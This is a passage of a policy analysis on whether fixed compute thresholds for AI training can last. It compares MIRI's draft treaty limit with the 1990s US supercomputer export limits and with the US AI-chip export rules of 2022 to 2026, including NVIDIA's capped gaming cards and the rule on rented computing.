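Epoch AI cautions that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. *How far behind are open models?*, which covers open models of all sizes, gives some support for this. Open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public tests, and by 8 to 10 months on private tests whose questions developers can't see.

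The pattern has continued on other consumer machines. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best open model that runs on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 to 47, though the most expensive MacBook Pro still had the same amount of memory.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that new frontier abilities will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. This holds only if developers keep publishing weights. The lag measures how quickly people who already own a gaming card can get a good model, and is very weak evidence of what they could train on the card.

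Training a model takes far more computing than running it. One RTX 5090 can run Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is on Epoch AI's list, but MIRI's analyst estimates that training it took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. At the speed Luo and colleagues measured in their cluster, and ignoring the shortage of memory, the same card would need about 104 years to train it. The 37 cards that MIRI's draft allows would need 2.8 years.

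A hardware limit can delay that training, but it doesn't affect access to weights that anyone can already download. The consumer lag therefore matters mainly for decisions about publishing models. It matters for the chip limit only indirectly, because each better published model gives a small cluster a better starting point for further training and better text to learn from.

### Whether every hardware limit expires

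Sceptics conclude that any hardware limit is temporary. An early source for this view is Sara Hooker's 2024 critique of computing thresholds, which MIRI itself cites when listing the weaknesses of such thresholds. Better data and algorithms can make a model more capable than one trained with more operations, and the effect of computing used after pretraining is uncertain.

Later evidence has made the case stronger. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post written the day after Anthropic's disclosure, calls the disclosure "really bad news" for most agreements that rely on verifying computing power, because clusters too small to monitor may soon be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities need. He noted that McCandlish spoke of most Claude models, so the strongest may have used more. He guessed that a model at the level of Claude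 Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP with the best methods of 2026.

Sixteen H100s, at the speed MIRI assumes, would need 200 years for that. How quickly better methods bring it within reach follows from one formula. Let D be the computing that a dangerous model would need with today's methods. Sixteen H100s can do 10^24 FLOP in two years, so the time until a two-year run on them is enough is:

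years = ln(D / 10^24) / ln(yearly rate)

| Computing needed with today's methods (D) | At 2.23-fold a year | At 6-fold a year | At 16-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 5.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 8.6 years | 3.9 years | 2.5 years |
| 10^28 FLOP | 11.5 years | 5.1 years | 3.3 years |

These are the dates when someone could start such a run, which would take two more years to finish. The table assumes, as Ho and colleagues do, that the yearly rate holds at every size of run. They say they lack the data to test this.

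A fixed limit eventually stops working if methods keep improving, as the sceptics argue, but they have not shown that this happens too soon for the limit to be useful. A limit that delays a catastrophe by five years could be very valuable, though five years is far less than the decades that MIRI thinks safety research might need.

### Slower research and larger budgets

MIRI replies that its ban on research would slow the improvement. Inspectors would also check that monitored runs use only algorithms from before the agreement. In MIRI's view, the number of operations would then be a better measure of ability than it is now.

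Progress would have to slow drastically for a limit of 16 H100-equivalents to last 20 years. If D is 10^26, methods could improve by no more than 26% a year, since 1.26^20 is about 100. On a logarithmic scale, that is about an eighth of the sixfold annual pace.

Some evidence suggests that a treaty could slow the fall in the computing needed for a given ability. AI companies spend billions of dollars on training data, and if much of the measured progress comes from that spending and from ever larger training runs, a treaty that stopped both would prevent a good part of that progress. Distillation would also eventually stop helping, because small groups could copy existing models but would have no stronger ones to learn from.

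However, existing models could undermine the research ban. MIRI's draft lets people keep using them, and some already speed up AI research considerably. MIRI acknowledges that restrictions on research would be harder to verify if many people had models that could do such work. Even if the ban nearly stopped human researchers, a few hundred copies of a capable model might continue the work undetected on a private server.

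The evidence on scale also gives some new support to Aarne and Petrie's reply that better methods leave the largest developers ahead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new design is 1.1 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. If many improvements work this way, small clusters gain less from each one, and the headline rates overstate how fast a limit of 16 loosens.

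Large developers are also buying more hardware. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown fourfold a year. A group that stays at 16 chips can still build more capable models over time, but it falls further behind large developers every year, even if it learns every new method immediately.

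## How computer export limits were raised again and again after 1991

Hardware has overtaken a fixed legal limit before. During and after the Cold War, the United States restricted exports of fast computers to countries such as the Soviet Union and China, mainly to slow their work on nuclear weapons, code-breaking and submarine hunting. Ordinary computers kept reaching what had once counted as supercomputer speeds under the rules, so officials repeatedly raised the main limit, from 195 million theoretical operations per second in June 1991 to 190,000 million in January 2002. That was an almost thousandfold increase, or one doubling about every 13 months.

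### The measure

The earliest version was a 1984 agreement under which the United States and Japan kept a list of the ten or so fastest computers and set security conditions for each sale, with no published performance number. In 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a public limit of 160 million FLOP/s, the peak speed of the Cray-1, a supercomputer from the 1970s. This history comes from *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study that the government commissioned.

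In 1990 the Western allies' export control committee adopted a new measure, composite theoretical performance. Its unit was the MTOPS, a million theoretical operations per second. For a single processor the rating was:

rating = R × (1/3 + word length / 96)

R is the peak number of operations per second, in millions, and the word length is the number of bits per number. At 64 bits the bracket equals 1, and at 32 bits it equals two thirds. In a machine whose processors shared one memory, the first processor counted in full and each additional one at 75%. Four 64-bit processors that could each do 900 million operations a second were therefore rated:

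- 900 + 3 × 0.75 × 900 = 2,925 MTOPS.

Like MTOPS, total processing performance, today's measure for AI chips, multiplies a peak speed by a factor based on the number of bits. Goodman and colleagues explain that the designers of MTOPS wanted a simple measure that didn't depend on software. The formula rated individual machines, not groups of computers that an owner had joined over an ordinary network.

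### The increases

In June 1991, the United States and Japan agreed that the sale of any computer above 195 MTOPS would require special safeguards, such as round-the-clock surveillance of the machine. By early 1993, Silicon Graphics was already building workstations above that limit, and an employee asked President Clinton to lift it when he visited the company. His administration wanted to raise the limit to 2,000 MTOPS but settled on 1,500 in talks with Japan.

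In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Japan and most Western European countries were in tier 1 and needed no licenses, while tier 4 countries, including Iran and Libya, could buy almost nothing. Tier 3 had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. The table lists the tier 3 limits from 1996 on and the official estimates of PC speed, which begin in 1999.

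| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Widely sold workstations and servers (MTOPS) | PCs and their chips (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | above 195 by early 1993 | – |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 4,000–5,000 in mid-1995 | – |
| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | about 7,500, forecast for 1997 | – |
| August 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | – | up to about 2,000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian, 12,500 military | – | above 2,000 |
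| August 2000 | 28,000 | 24,000–26,000, forecast for the next few months | 3,000–4,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | – | – |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | about 190,000, forecast | 6,000–12,000 in 2004 |

The 2004 figure is for new desktop computers and comes from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for Congress.

After 1996, officials raised the limit mostly to keep it above what servers could do. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, explains how they chose 28,000. Industry expected eight-processor servers rated at 26,000 to be widely available in early 2001, so officials set the limit slightly higher.

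The 2002 increase was based on a forecast that 32-processor servers would soon be common. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) criticized the justification for the increase, and according to IT World Canada, the agency found that only one of ten companies surveyed had such a machine. Hewlett-Packard, the chip's biggest backer, had not gone beyond 16 processors. The limit rose 6.8-fold in 17 months, largely because officials assumed that servers would contain more processors. By 2004 it equaled the combined performance of 16 to 32 new desktop computers.

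### The Stanford rule

Goodman and colleagues wanted to replace this bargaining with a method that anyone could repeat. Their rule sets a floor and a ceiling:

- The floor is the speed of the fastest machine that governments can't realistically control, or of the fastest machine the targeted countries already have, whichever is higher.
- The ceiling is the lowest speed that any sensitive use above the floor requires.

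A limit makes sense only between the floor and the ceiling. A limit below the floor would burden exporters without stopping anyone from getting the computers, and a limit above the ceiling would allow exports of computers with sensitive uses. If the floor rises above the performance that every sensitive use requires, no valid limit remains, and Goodman and colleagues say the policy itself then comes into question.

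The floor depends on how a machine is sold as well as how fast it is. A computer is hard to control if it is small, cheap, easy to upgrade, sold through dealers and in use at thousands of sites. Second-hand sales also make control harder, so Goodman and colleagues treated a model as uncontrollable about two years after its release. Silicon Graphics' Challenge servers met most of these conditions. A buyer could get a small one that fell below the export limit for a few hundred thousand dollars or less, then add processors without the company's help.

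For mid-1995 they put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of sensitive uses began at about 7,000, and another, which included battlefield surveillance and defense against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. That left room for a limit between 5,000 and 7,000, but they expected the floor to reach 7,500 by 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000, which would put it above where both groups began. They recommended a review at least once a year.

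The ceiling could also fall, because better algorithms gradually reduce the computing that a given task needs. Goodman and colleagues therefore described the minimum requirement of each use as drifting downward over time. The case for controls depended on new, more demanding uses continuing to appear.

The government used the study to justify its 1996 limits but didn't follow the rule. It set the limit for military buyers at 2,000, well below a floor of 4,000 to 5,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reports that officials could not explain why.

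GAO also found no empirical evidence for the study's claim that the machines were uncontrollable, and noted that the study's estimate of how many units a company could track ranged from 200 to several thousand. Government agencies had no evidence that countries of concern had secretly upgraded American computers. GAO's inquiries suggested that machines above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to tier 3 countries from foreign sources without restrictions.

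The criticism is fair, because the floor determines the limit and was largely a matter of judgment. The forecast proved more reliable than the evidence behind it. By late 2000, industry expected a four-processor server to be rated at about 24,000, well above the 16,000 that Goodman and colleagues had predicted.

*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a 1998 follow-up study for CISAC by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker. It had become difficult to find a use that was extremely important, that a hostile country would pursue effectively, and that needed a computer governments could still control. According to a 1999 government review posted by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the security agencies saw no definite line between levels of computing power.

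Under the Stanford rule, this was a reason to consider ending the limit, but officials raised it instead. GAO counted 47 military applications that had run on computers rated between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the August 2000 increase freed from control.

### The 1998 law and the Apple G4

Congress had already tried to slow the increases. After the 1996 change, export licenses for these computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, and 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine.

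The defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Officials then had ten days to object, and if they did, the sale needed a license. The department also had to check every such computer after delivery. To raise the limits, the President had to report to Congress on whether other countries sold comparable machines, what military uses the computers freed from control could have, and how those uses would affect national security.

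The law also delayed increases in the notification threshold. A rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (1999), as the export agency was then called, raised the threshold from 2,000 to 6,500, but only about 180 days after the President's report of July 26, in late January 2000. Meanwhile, chip makers were about to sell PC processors rated above 2,000.

Apple's Power Mac G4 went on sale during the wait. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* says the government banned sales of even the slowest, 400-megahertz model in 50 countries. Apple used the ban in an advertisement, saying that the government had classed a personal computer as a weapon and that PCs with Intel's Pentium chips were harmless.

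Tom's Hardware dates the government's decision to raise the limit to January 2000. Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* says Clinton made the decision months earlier and only its effect was delayed, which matches the rule. The word "ban" also seems too strong. Exporting a computer between 2,000 and 12,300 MTOPS to a civilian buyer required ten days' notice, and a license only if an agency objected.

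Even so, the procedure was unworkable for a mass-market product. Industry analysts expected tens of thousands of machines above 2,000 MTOPS within months, and the law required an official to visit each one shipped to a tier 3 country. GAO reported in 1998 that embassy staff had made 20 such checks on digital computers in three years and special teams had made 19 more visits in 1997.

Japan had a similar episode in 2000. Press reports that April said the trade ministry had classed Sony's PlayStation 2 as a product with possible military uses, because its graphics processor was good enough to help guide a missile. Anyone taking more than 50,000 yen worth of the equipment abroad needed permission. A console cost 39,800 yen, so a traveler could take only one without permission. Sony still launched it in America that autumn. The Japanese rule concerned graphics, not MTOPS, but both cases arose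 because the rules covered consumer goods that their drafters had not had in mind.

### Clusters of cheap computers

While officials adjusted the limit for single machines, researchers were linking ordinary ones into clusters. By 1999, clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the government set in August 2000. Ignoring losses, that takes about 20 processors at 3,500 MTOPS each. GAO's 2000 report includes pictures of clusters at Clemson University in South Carolina and at a research center in India, a tier 3 country. The agency concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective.

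Goodman and colleagues had considered clusters in 1995 and decided not to base the floor on them. Networks between workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside a supercomputer, so clusters worked well only when each computer could do its share mostly alone, and they did poorly at tasks like weather prediction. Los Alamos scientists told GAO that building a cluster was relatively easy, but running one took a lot of manual work because clusters didn't come with the software that automated such jobs.

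This position was reasonable in 1995, but it became less so as networks and software improved. It also led to a growing gap between the official limit and the computing power people could actually assemble. Raising the limit could spare the government the embarrassment of restricting desktop computers, but it couldn't close that gap.

GAO collected a dozen alternatives, several of which resemble modern proposals to tie limits to hardware on the market. Sandia National Laboratory suggested that officials list the chips that had entered mass production in the past six months and set the limit at a multiple of one chip's speed. A chip might qualify for the list after, say, 100 or 500 commercial sales in the United States. Critics doubted the sales data and objected that the method had nothing to do with national security. Other proposals would have restricted only machines fast enough for the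 list of the world's 500 most powerful computers, or raised the limit to the speed that clusters could reach.

Before the MTOPS limits ran into trouble, an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and recommended an index.

### Adjusted peak performance

By 2000, officials and manufacturers agreed that MTOPS had become a poor measure. The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and didn't count how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory. Experts from government, industry and academia found at a 1997 meeting that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

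In 2006 the government replaced it with adjusted peak performance, which other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among some 40 countries, had also accepted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives the unit as the weighted teraflop. The formula adds up the processors in a machine:

adjusted peak performance = sum of (64-bit speed in trillions of FLOP/s × weight)

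The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, the specialized kind used in traditional supercomputers, and 0.3 for all other processors. According to GAO (2006), the President told Congress that the new formula was easier to calculate and better at identifying high-end, special-order machines.

The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, and for machines built from ordinary chips it was much looser than the old one. The 32-processor servers behind the 190,000 MTOPS limit used Intel's Itanium chips, which could do about 4 billion 64-bit operations a second each:

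- 32 × 0.004 × 0.3 = 0.038 weighted teraflops.

A company could therefore export a machine about 20 times as powerful as before. Changing the unit raised the limit more than any announced increase after 1991 had.

The increases then resumed. Wassenaar members agreed on a higher limit in December 2009, but the President's report did not reach Congress until February 2011, according to *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, Visual Compliance's copy of the American rule. That rule doubled the limit to 1.5, and by 2024 the limit had reached 70. It rose 93-fold from 2006 to 2024, doubling about every 2.8 years.

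Measuring 64-bit arithmetic separated gaming cards from chips built for scientific work, which raising the limit couldn't do. NVIDIA gives its gaming cards very little 64-bit capacity because games don't need it, unlike scientific simulations. The RTX 5090 does about 1.6 trillion 64-bit operations a second, for a score of about 0.5 weighted teraflops, which is below the 2006 limit. An H100 scores about 20, or 40 times as much, though its total processing performance is only 2.4 times the RTX 5090's.

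### Where the comparison with AI chips holds

Using 64-bit arithmetic to separate gaming cards from data-center chips won't work for AI. Gaming cards need the same low-precision matrix circuits as data-center chips, because games now use small neural networks to sharpen images. Unless games stop needing those circuits, no number format will separate the two kinds of chip as cleanly as 64-bit arithmetic did.

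The problem of clustering applies almost directly to AI chips, because the American limit covers single chips, as the MTOPS limit covered single machines. MIRI's draft treaty avoids the 1990s mistake by counting linked chips together, but inspectors would have to find the clusters, while customs officers enforcing the MTOPS limit only had to read a label.

Under the 1995 Stanford rule, there is no valid limit for that treaty, because the floor is above the ceiling. The treaty's drafters doubt that governments could easily find clusters below about 100 H100-equivalents, which puts the floor near 100, while their own limit puts the ceiling near 16.

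MIRI could reply that the test was made for a different purpose. Goodman and colleagues weighed lost computer sales against a modest delay to foreign weapons programs, and by that measure a control that could often be evaded was hardly worth having. If one hidden training run could kill everyone, a limit that stops most of the people who might try is valuable even if it misses some. This reply seems right if a single run could do that, but MIRI would have to give up the claim that the limit is enforceable in the ordinary sense.

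In the 1990s, the floor rose quickly while the ceiling, the computing power needed for a given military task, fell slowly. With AI, better training methods probably lower the ceiling faster than gaming cards raise the floor.

The lack of a disaster after officials raised the computer limits is weak evidence that raising an AI limit would be safe. A weapons program needed more than a fast computer. A 1998 Energy Department study, summarized by GAO, found that the value of a fast computer depended on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on good data from nuclear tests, which few countries had. A new nuclear state could design a simple bomb on a personal computer. Training an AI model also takes data and skill, but much of the data and many of the methods are public, so getting enough computing power is a larger part of the obstacle.

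## What happened to the US AI-chip limit from 2022 to 2026

The US limit on computer exports rose nearly eightfold in its first three years, from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. The main limit on AI chips, a TPP of 4,800, has not changed since October 2022. Over that time, NVIDIA's best gaming card has gone from about half that limit to 40% above it. The Bureau of Industry and Security has instead changed which chips, buyers and sales the limit applies to.

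| Date of rule | Chips that need a license for China | Other change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 4,800 and fast links to other chips | – |
| October 2023 | data-center chips with 4,800, or with 1,600 and high density | advance notice for gaming cards at 4,800 or more |
| January 2025 | unchanged | worldwide licensing, never enforced |
| January 2026 | unchanged | easier review below 21,000 |
| November 2026 | unchanged | license for renting out more than 12,000,000 in total to Chinese companies |

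### October 2022: speed and links together

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a license for sale to China if it met both of these conditions:

- Its links to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions and leaving out traffic to memory.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, was at least 4,800.

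A chip meets the speed condition at 300 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers. Officials reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, meaning they would normally refuse them.

The limit's numbers closely match those of NVIDIA's A100, the company's main data-center chip of 2020. The A100 does 312 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, for a score of 4,992, and its links carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second in the A800 and then the H800, without reducing the computing speed, and kept selling in China.

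The link condition also exempted gaming cards. The RTX 4090 went on sale five days after officials announced the rule. It scores 5,285, but it exchanges data with other chips only through its PCIe slot, at about 64 gigabytes per second. Chinese shops could therefore freely sell it for a year, even though its speed exceeded the limit.

The wording of the speed condition also caused problems. It used the highest bit length of any input or output. AI chips often multiply 8-bit integers and keep the running total in 32 bits, so a literal reading would have quadrupled the score of that operation. Companies also complained that "operations" had no agreed meaning. In 2023 the bureau began counting multiply-accumulates and using only the bit length of the multiplication's inputs, which produced the TPP formula now in force.

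The 2022 rule also set a much lower threshold of 8 trillion operations per second. Chips above it need a license mainly for export to countries such as Iran, Syria and North Korea. Any Windows laptop with Microsoft's Copilot+ label has a chip rated for at least five times that speed. In 2023 the bureau kept the threshold at 8 trillion but made chips above it eligible for an existing exception for consumer communications devices, because it considered them low-level items.

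### October 2023: density and the consumer exemption

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the link condition that had kept the H800 outside the limit. The bureau said in reply to a public comment that it was keeping the condition, but the legal text does not include it.

The rule added performance density and split chips by whether the manufacturer designs or markets them for data centers. The table shows what an exporter needs to sell to China.

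| Chip's TPP and density | Designed or marketed for data centers | Not designed or marketed for data centers |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | license | advance notice |
| TPP from 1,600 to 4,800, density of 5.92 or more | license | nothing |
| TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 with density from 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP from 1,600 to 4,800 with density from 3.2 to 5.92 | advance notice | nothing |
| Anything lower | nothing | nothing |

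The lower part of the right-hand column shows the consumer exemption. Without it, the density test would have caught much of NVIDIA's gaming range. The RTX 4070 has a TPP of 1,866 and a density of about 6.3, and the RTX 4080 has 3,119 and about 8.2. Both would have needed a license, and the older RTX 3090 would have needed notice.

Whether a chip needs a license for China can depend on whether it is sold as a data-center product. NVIDIA's L4, a small data-center card, needs one, while the RTX 4070, which is built on the same chip design, does not. The L4's TPP is about 1,940, only 4% higher than the RTX 4070's.

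The bureau said it wanted to ensure that its new thresholds "do not increasingly control certain non-datacenter ICs" (integrated circuits) in future. The exemption works well for cards with a TPP under 4,800. A mid-range RTX 5060 Ti has a TPP of about 1,520, so a successor with a 6% higher TPP would pass 1,600, but this would create no new obligations for anyone.

The exemption stops at 4,800. The exporter of a faster gaming card must have a written purchase order and notify the bureau before the first shipment. The bureau and other agencies then have 25 days to review the notice and can refuse it. The exporter may not sell to military users. The bureau expected about 3,000 notices a year for gaming cards and the middle tier of data-center chips combined, and about 200 additional license applications. Exporters must give notice only for shipments to Macau and countries under a US arms embargo,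 such as China. They can ship gaming cards to other restricted destinations, such as Vietnam or Saudi Arabia, without notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) later put the two cases into separate exceptions.

Officials seem to have known that the exemption depended on a vague phrase. They asked the public how to define more precisely which chips were "not designed or marketed" for data centers, and they told a commenter that numerical thresholds "over time may need to be reevaluated".

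They also suggested a technical alternative, in which a manufacturer could build sets of, for example, up to 256 AI chips that could not exchange data with the outside at more than 1 gigabyte per second. The bureau could then exempt these sets, since nobody could combine many of them into one large training run. That idea has not held up well. The limit equals 8 gigabits per second, and in the *Streaming DiLoCo* simulations, chips in separate places stayed almost fully busy at 4 gigabits per second. A single set of 256 H100s would also be 16 times the size of the cluster that MIRI's draft treaty allows.

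### The RTX 4090, 4090D and 5090D

The RTX 4090's TPP is 10% above 4,800, so from November 2023 it needed notice for China. An exporter could still ship it if no agency objected, but NVIDIA took the surer course and built a card that needs no notice. The RTX 4090D, which it announced in December 2023, has 456 Tensor Cores where the RTX 4090 has 512, at the same advertised clock speed:

- 456 × 128 multiply-accumulates × 2.52 billion ticks × 2 = 294.2 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits
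- 294.2 × 16 = 4,707

The next generation exceeded the limit by more, and NVIDIA reduced its performance in a different way. The RTX 5090D has the same number of graphics cores and the same memory as the RTX 5090, but NVIDIA advertises it at 2,375 "AI TOPS", compared with 3,352 for the RTX 5090. Both are sparse 4-bit figures, so the RTX 5090D's TPP is 2,375 / 2 × 4 = 4,750.

| Gaming card | TPP | Compared with 4,800 | What NVIDIA cut |
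|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 10% above | – |
| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 2% below | 11% of the cores |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 40% above | – |
| RTX 5090D | 4,750 | 1% below | 29% of the advertised AI speed |

Manufacturers design chips to a fixed limit. The Chinese versions of Nvidia's gaming cards, the RTX 4090D and RTX 5090D, are both within 2% of the limit, and the H20 is similarly close to its own threshold. This is a weakness when the aim is to keep capable chips away from a buyer, because the manufacturer will deliver as much performance as the limit permits. The advantage for consumer hardware is that the limit held. From the RTX 4090D to the RTX 5090D, the best gaming card that anyone could sell in China without notice gained 1% in TPP, while the best card elsewhere gained 27% over the RTX 4090. Nvidia, which has most of the market, capped its own product, and officials did not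 have to inspect shops or homes.

The cuts made to meet the limit also came to affect games less. Removing cores from the RTX 4090D slowed games as well as AI. The RTX 5090D keeps its graphics speed and has only slower matrix arithmetic, which games use much less. This is some evidence that a fixed limit need not eventually ruin gaming cards, at least while games can manage with the matrix arithmetic it allows.

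It is less clear how much the cap slows training. Gaming cards normally train at half their rated speed. Half speed for the RTX 5090 is 419 trillion FLOP/s at 8 bits, which would score 3,352, well below the RTX 5090D's cap of 4,750. The RTX 5090D's legal score would be the same whether NVIDIA slowed all matrix operations by the same proportion or limited only the peak rate. The card would train 29% more slowly than the RTX 5090 in the first case, but might train just as fast in the second.

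The score also relies on the manufacturer's published specifications, so an owner who raised the RTX 4090D's clock speed by 2% would have a card above 4,800 without changing its rating. Because the limit applies to single chips, a Chinese buyer can put as many RTX 5090Ds in one room as they can afford and power. Fifty-four of them together exceed MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

### 2025: a rule that nobody enforced

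In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the chip controls again and added a control on the weights of some unpublished AI models. It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with rules that varied by country group.

The chip threshold stayed at 4,800 TPP, but the rule also introduced limits on the total TPP that could be exported. Most countries would each have had a limit of 790 million through 2027, about 50,000 H100s. Up to 26.9 million a year per buyer, about 1,700 H100s, would not have counted toward the country's limit. These were aggregate limits like those MIRI wants, but they were far larger and applied only to exports.

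In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The text stayed in the regulations until the bureau formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. According to law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the delay left companies unsure whether parts of the rule that restated older guidance still applied. The budgets never had any effect, so they provide no evidence about how well such limits work.

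Officials also tightened the limit without changing any published number. In April 2025 they told NVIDIA by letter that the H20 needed an export license, although its TPP is half the 4,800 threshold.

### January 2026: a second number above the first

The January 2026 rule kept the license threshold at a TPP of 4,800 but changed how officials judge applications. They now decide case by case for chips below both a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. They still presume denial for chips above either limit.

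The Bureau of Industry and Security named two chips as examples, NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The new threshold is less than 1% above the TPP of a chip already on sale. Officials appear to have set it to fit existing products, whereas NVIDIA had designed its gaming cards to fit an earlier limit.

Consumer hardware had no part in this change. The bureau said it wanted to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI. Oddly for gamers, though, NVIDIA can apply to sell China the H200, which has 3.3 times the TPP of the RTX 5090D, a gaming card that NVIDIA slowed down for the Chinese market. The full RTX 5090 is far below both new limits, so NVIDIA could in principle apply to sell that too.

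Applicants must meet many conditions besides the cap on volume. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the seller must list any remote users from China and six other countries. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment to confirm the chip's TPP, bandwidth and memory. This is a new kind of check, because TPP figures otherwise come from the manufacturer. It would also catch a chip that is faster than advertised, but it applies only to chips sold under this policy, which excludes gaming cards with a TPP below 4,800.

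The easier review covers only direct exports from the United States to buyers in China and Macau. Officials still presume denial for shipments from third countries or to Chinese companies' data centers abroad. The bureau expected only about 100 more applications a year.

### November 2026: a limit on rented computing

A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could still rent them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014.

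The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, narrows that gap. It requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the sender knows the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or with a parent company there. According to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the rules on physical shipments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.

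Both law firms give the meaning of "significant" as more than 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP, at one data center or across several that share work as a single system. That equals:

- 758 H100s;
- 200 Blackwell Ultra chips, which fit in three of NVIDIA's 72-chip server racks;
- 1,790 RTX 5090s.

The new threshold, equivalent to 758 H100s, is 47 times the 16 H100-equivalents in MIRI's draft. At MIRI's assumed training speed, 758 H100s would reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of about 32 million, nearly three times the new threshold, so a company with a cluster just under the threshold could repeat the V3 run in about five months.

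TPP is a rate, so the threshold limits how many chips a company can use at once but not how long it can use them. A customer who rents 800 H100s for an afternoon exceeds the threshold, while one who rents 700 for a year stays under it and could do about 2 × 10^25 operations, five times the estimate for DeepSeek-R1.

The aggregate limit also depends on the 4,800 threshold, because the license requirement applies to chips on the existing control list. A data center full of RTX 5090s would count toward the limit, but one full of RTX 5090Ds appears not to, however many it holds, because those cards are not on the list.

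Morrison Foerster's summary of the rule's changes lists no new threshold for single chips. The 12,000,000 threshold could still change, because the public can comment until January 19, 2027. The firm says companies should comment on the threshold and on how linked data centers are added together. It also suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from their other computing. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

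### Which of the three views the record supports

The record since 2022 offers little support for the expectation that limits rise with consumer hardware. In the 1990s, whole classes of ordinary computers exceeded the limits, and officials relaxed them each time. Since 2022, a gaming card has exceeded the limit of 4,800 twice, but officials kept it unchanged because the notice procedure and NVIDIA's redesigned cards dealt with the problem. The one large loosening, in January 2026, was for data-center chips.

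The comparison is not quite fair to them, because only the most expensive card in each generation has exceeded the limit so far. The RTX 5080 has a TPP of 3,602. If its successor improves by the product line's average, it will score about 4,950, just over the limit. NVIDIA would then have to cap two cards instead of one, or wait 25 days for permission to sell a much more popular product. This can't be tested until the next generation arrives, likely in 2028.

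US rules contain one limit that rises on a schedule, which shows that officials can write such increases into chip rules. In its January 2025 rule on due diligence by chip factories, the bureau set a limit of 30 billion transistors. A packaged chip below that limit can escape the presumption that it is a restricted data-center chip. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. That is about 7% a year, much slower than gaming cards improve.

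The record from 2022 to 2026 supports a fixed limit better than the history of the 1990s did. The US limit stayed in place for four years while consumer hardware passed it, and the dominant manufacturer made cards that stayed below it. But the rule restricts sales to certain countries, so it does not affect someone who buys an RTX 5090 in Texas. MIRI's treaty would apply to that buyer too. The export controls therefore provide almost no evidence about whether people would accept a fixed limit on what they may own.

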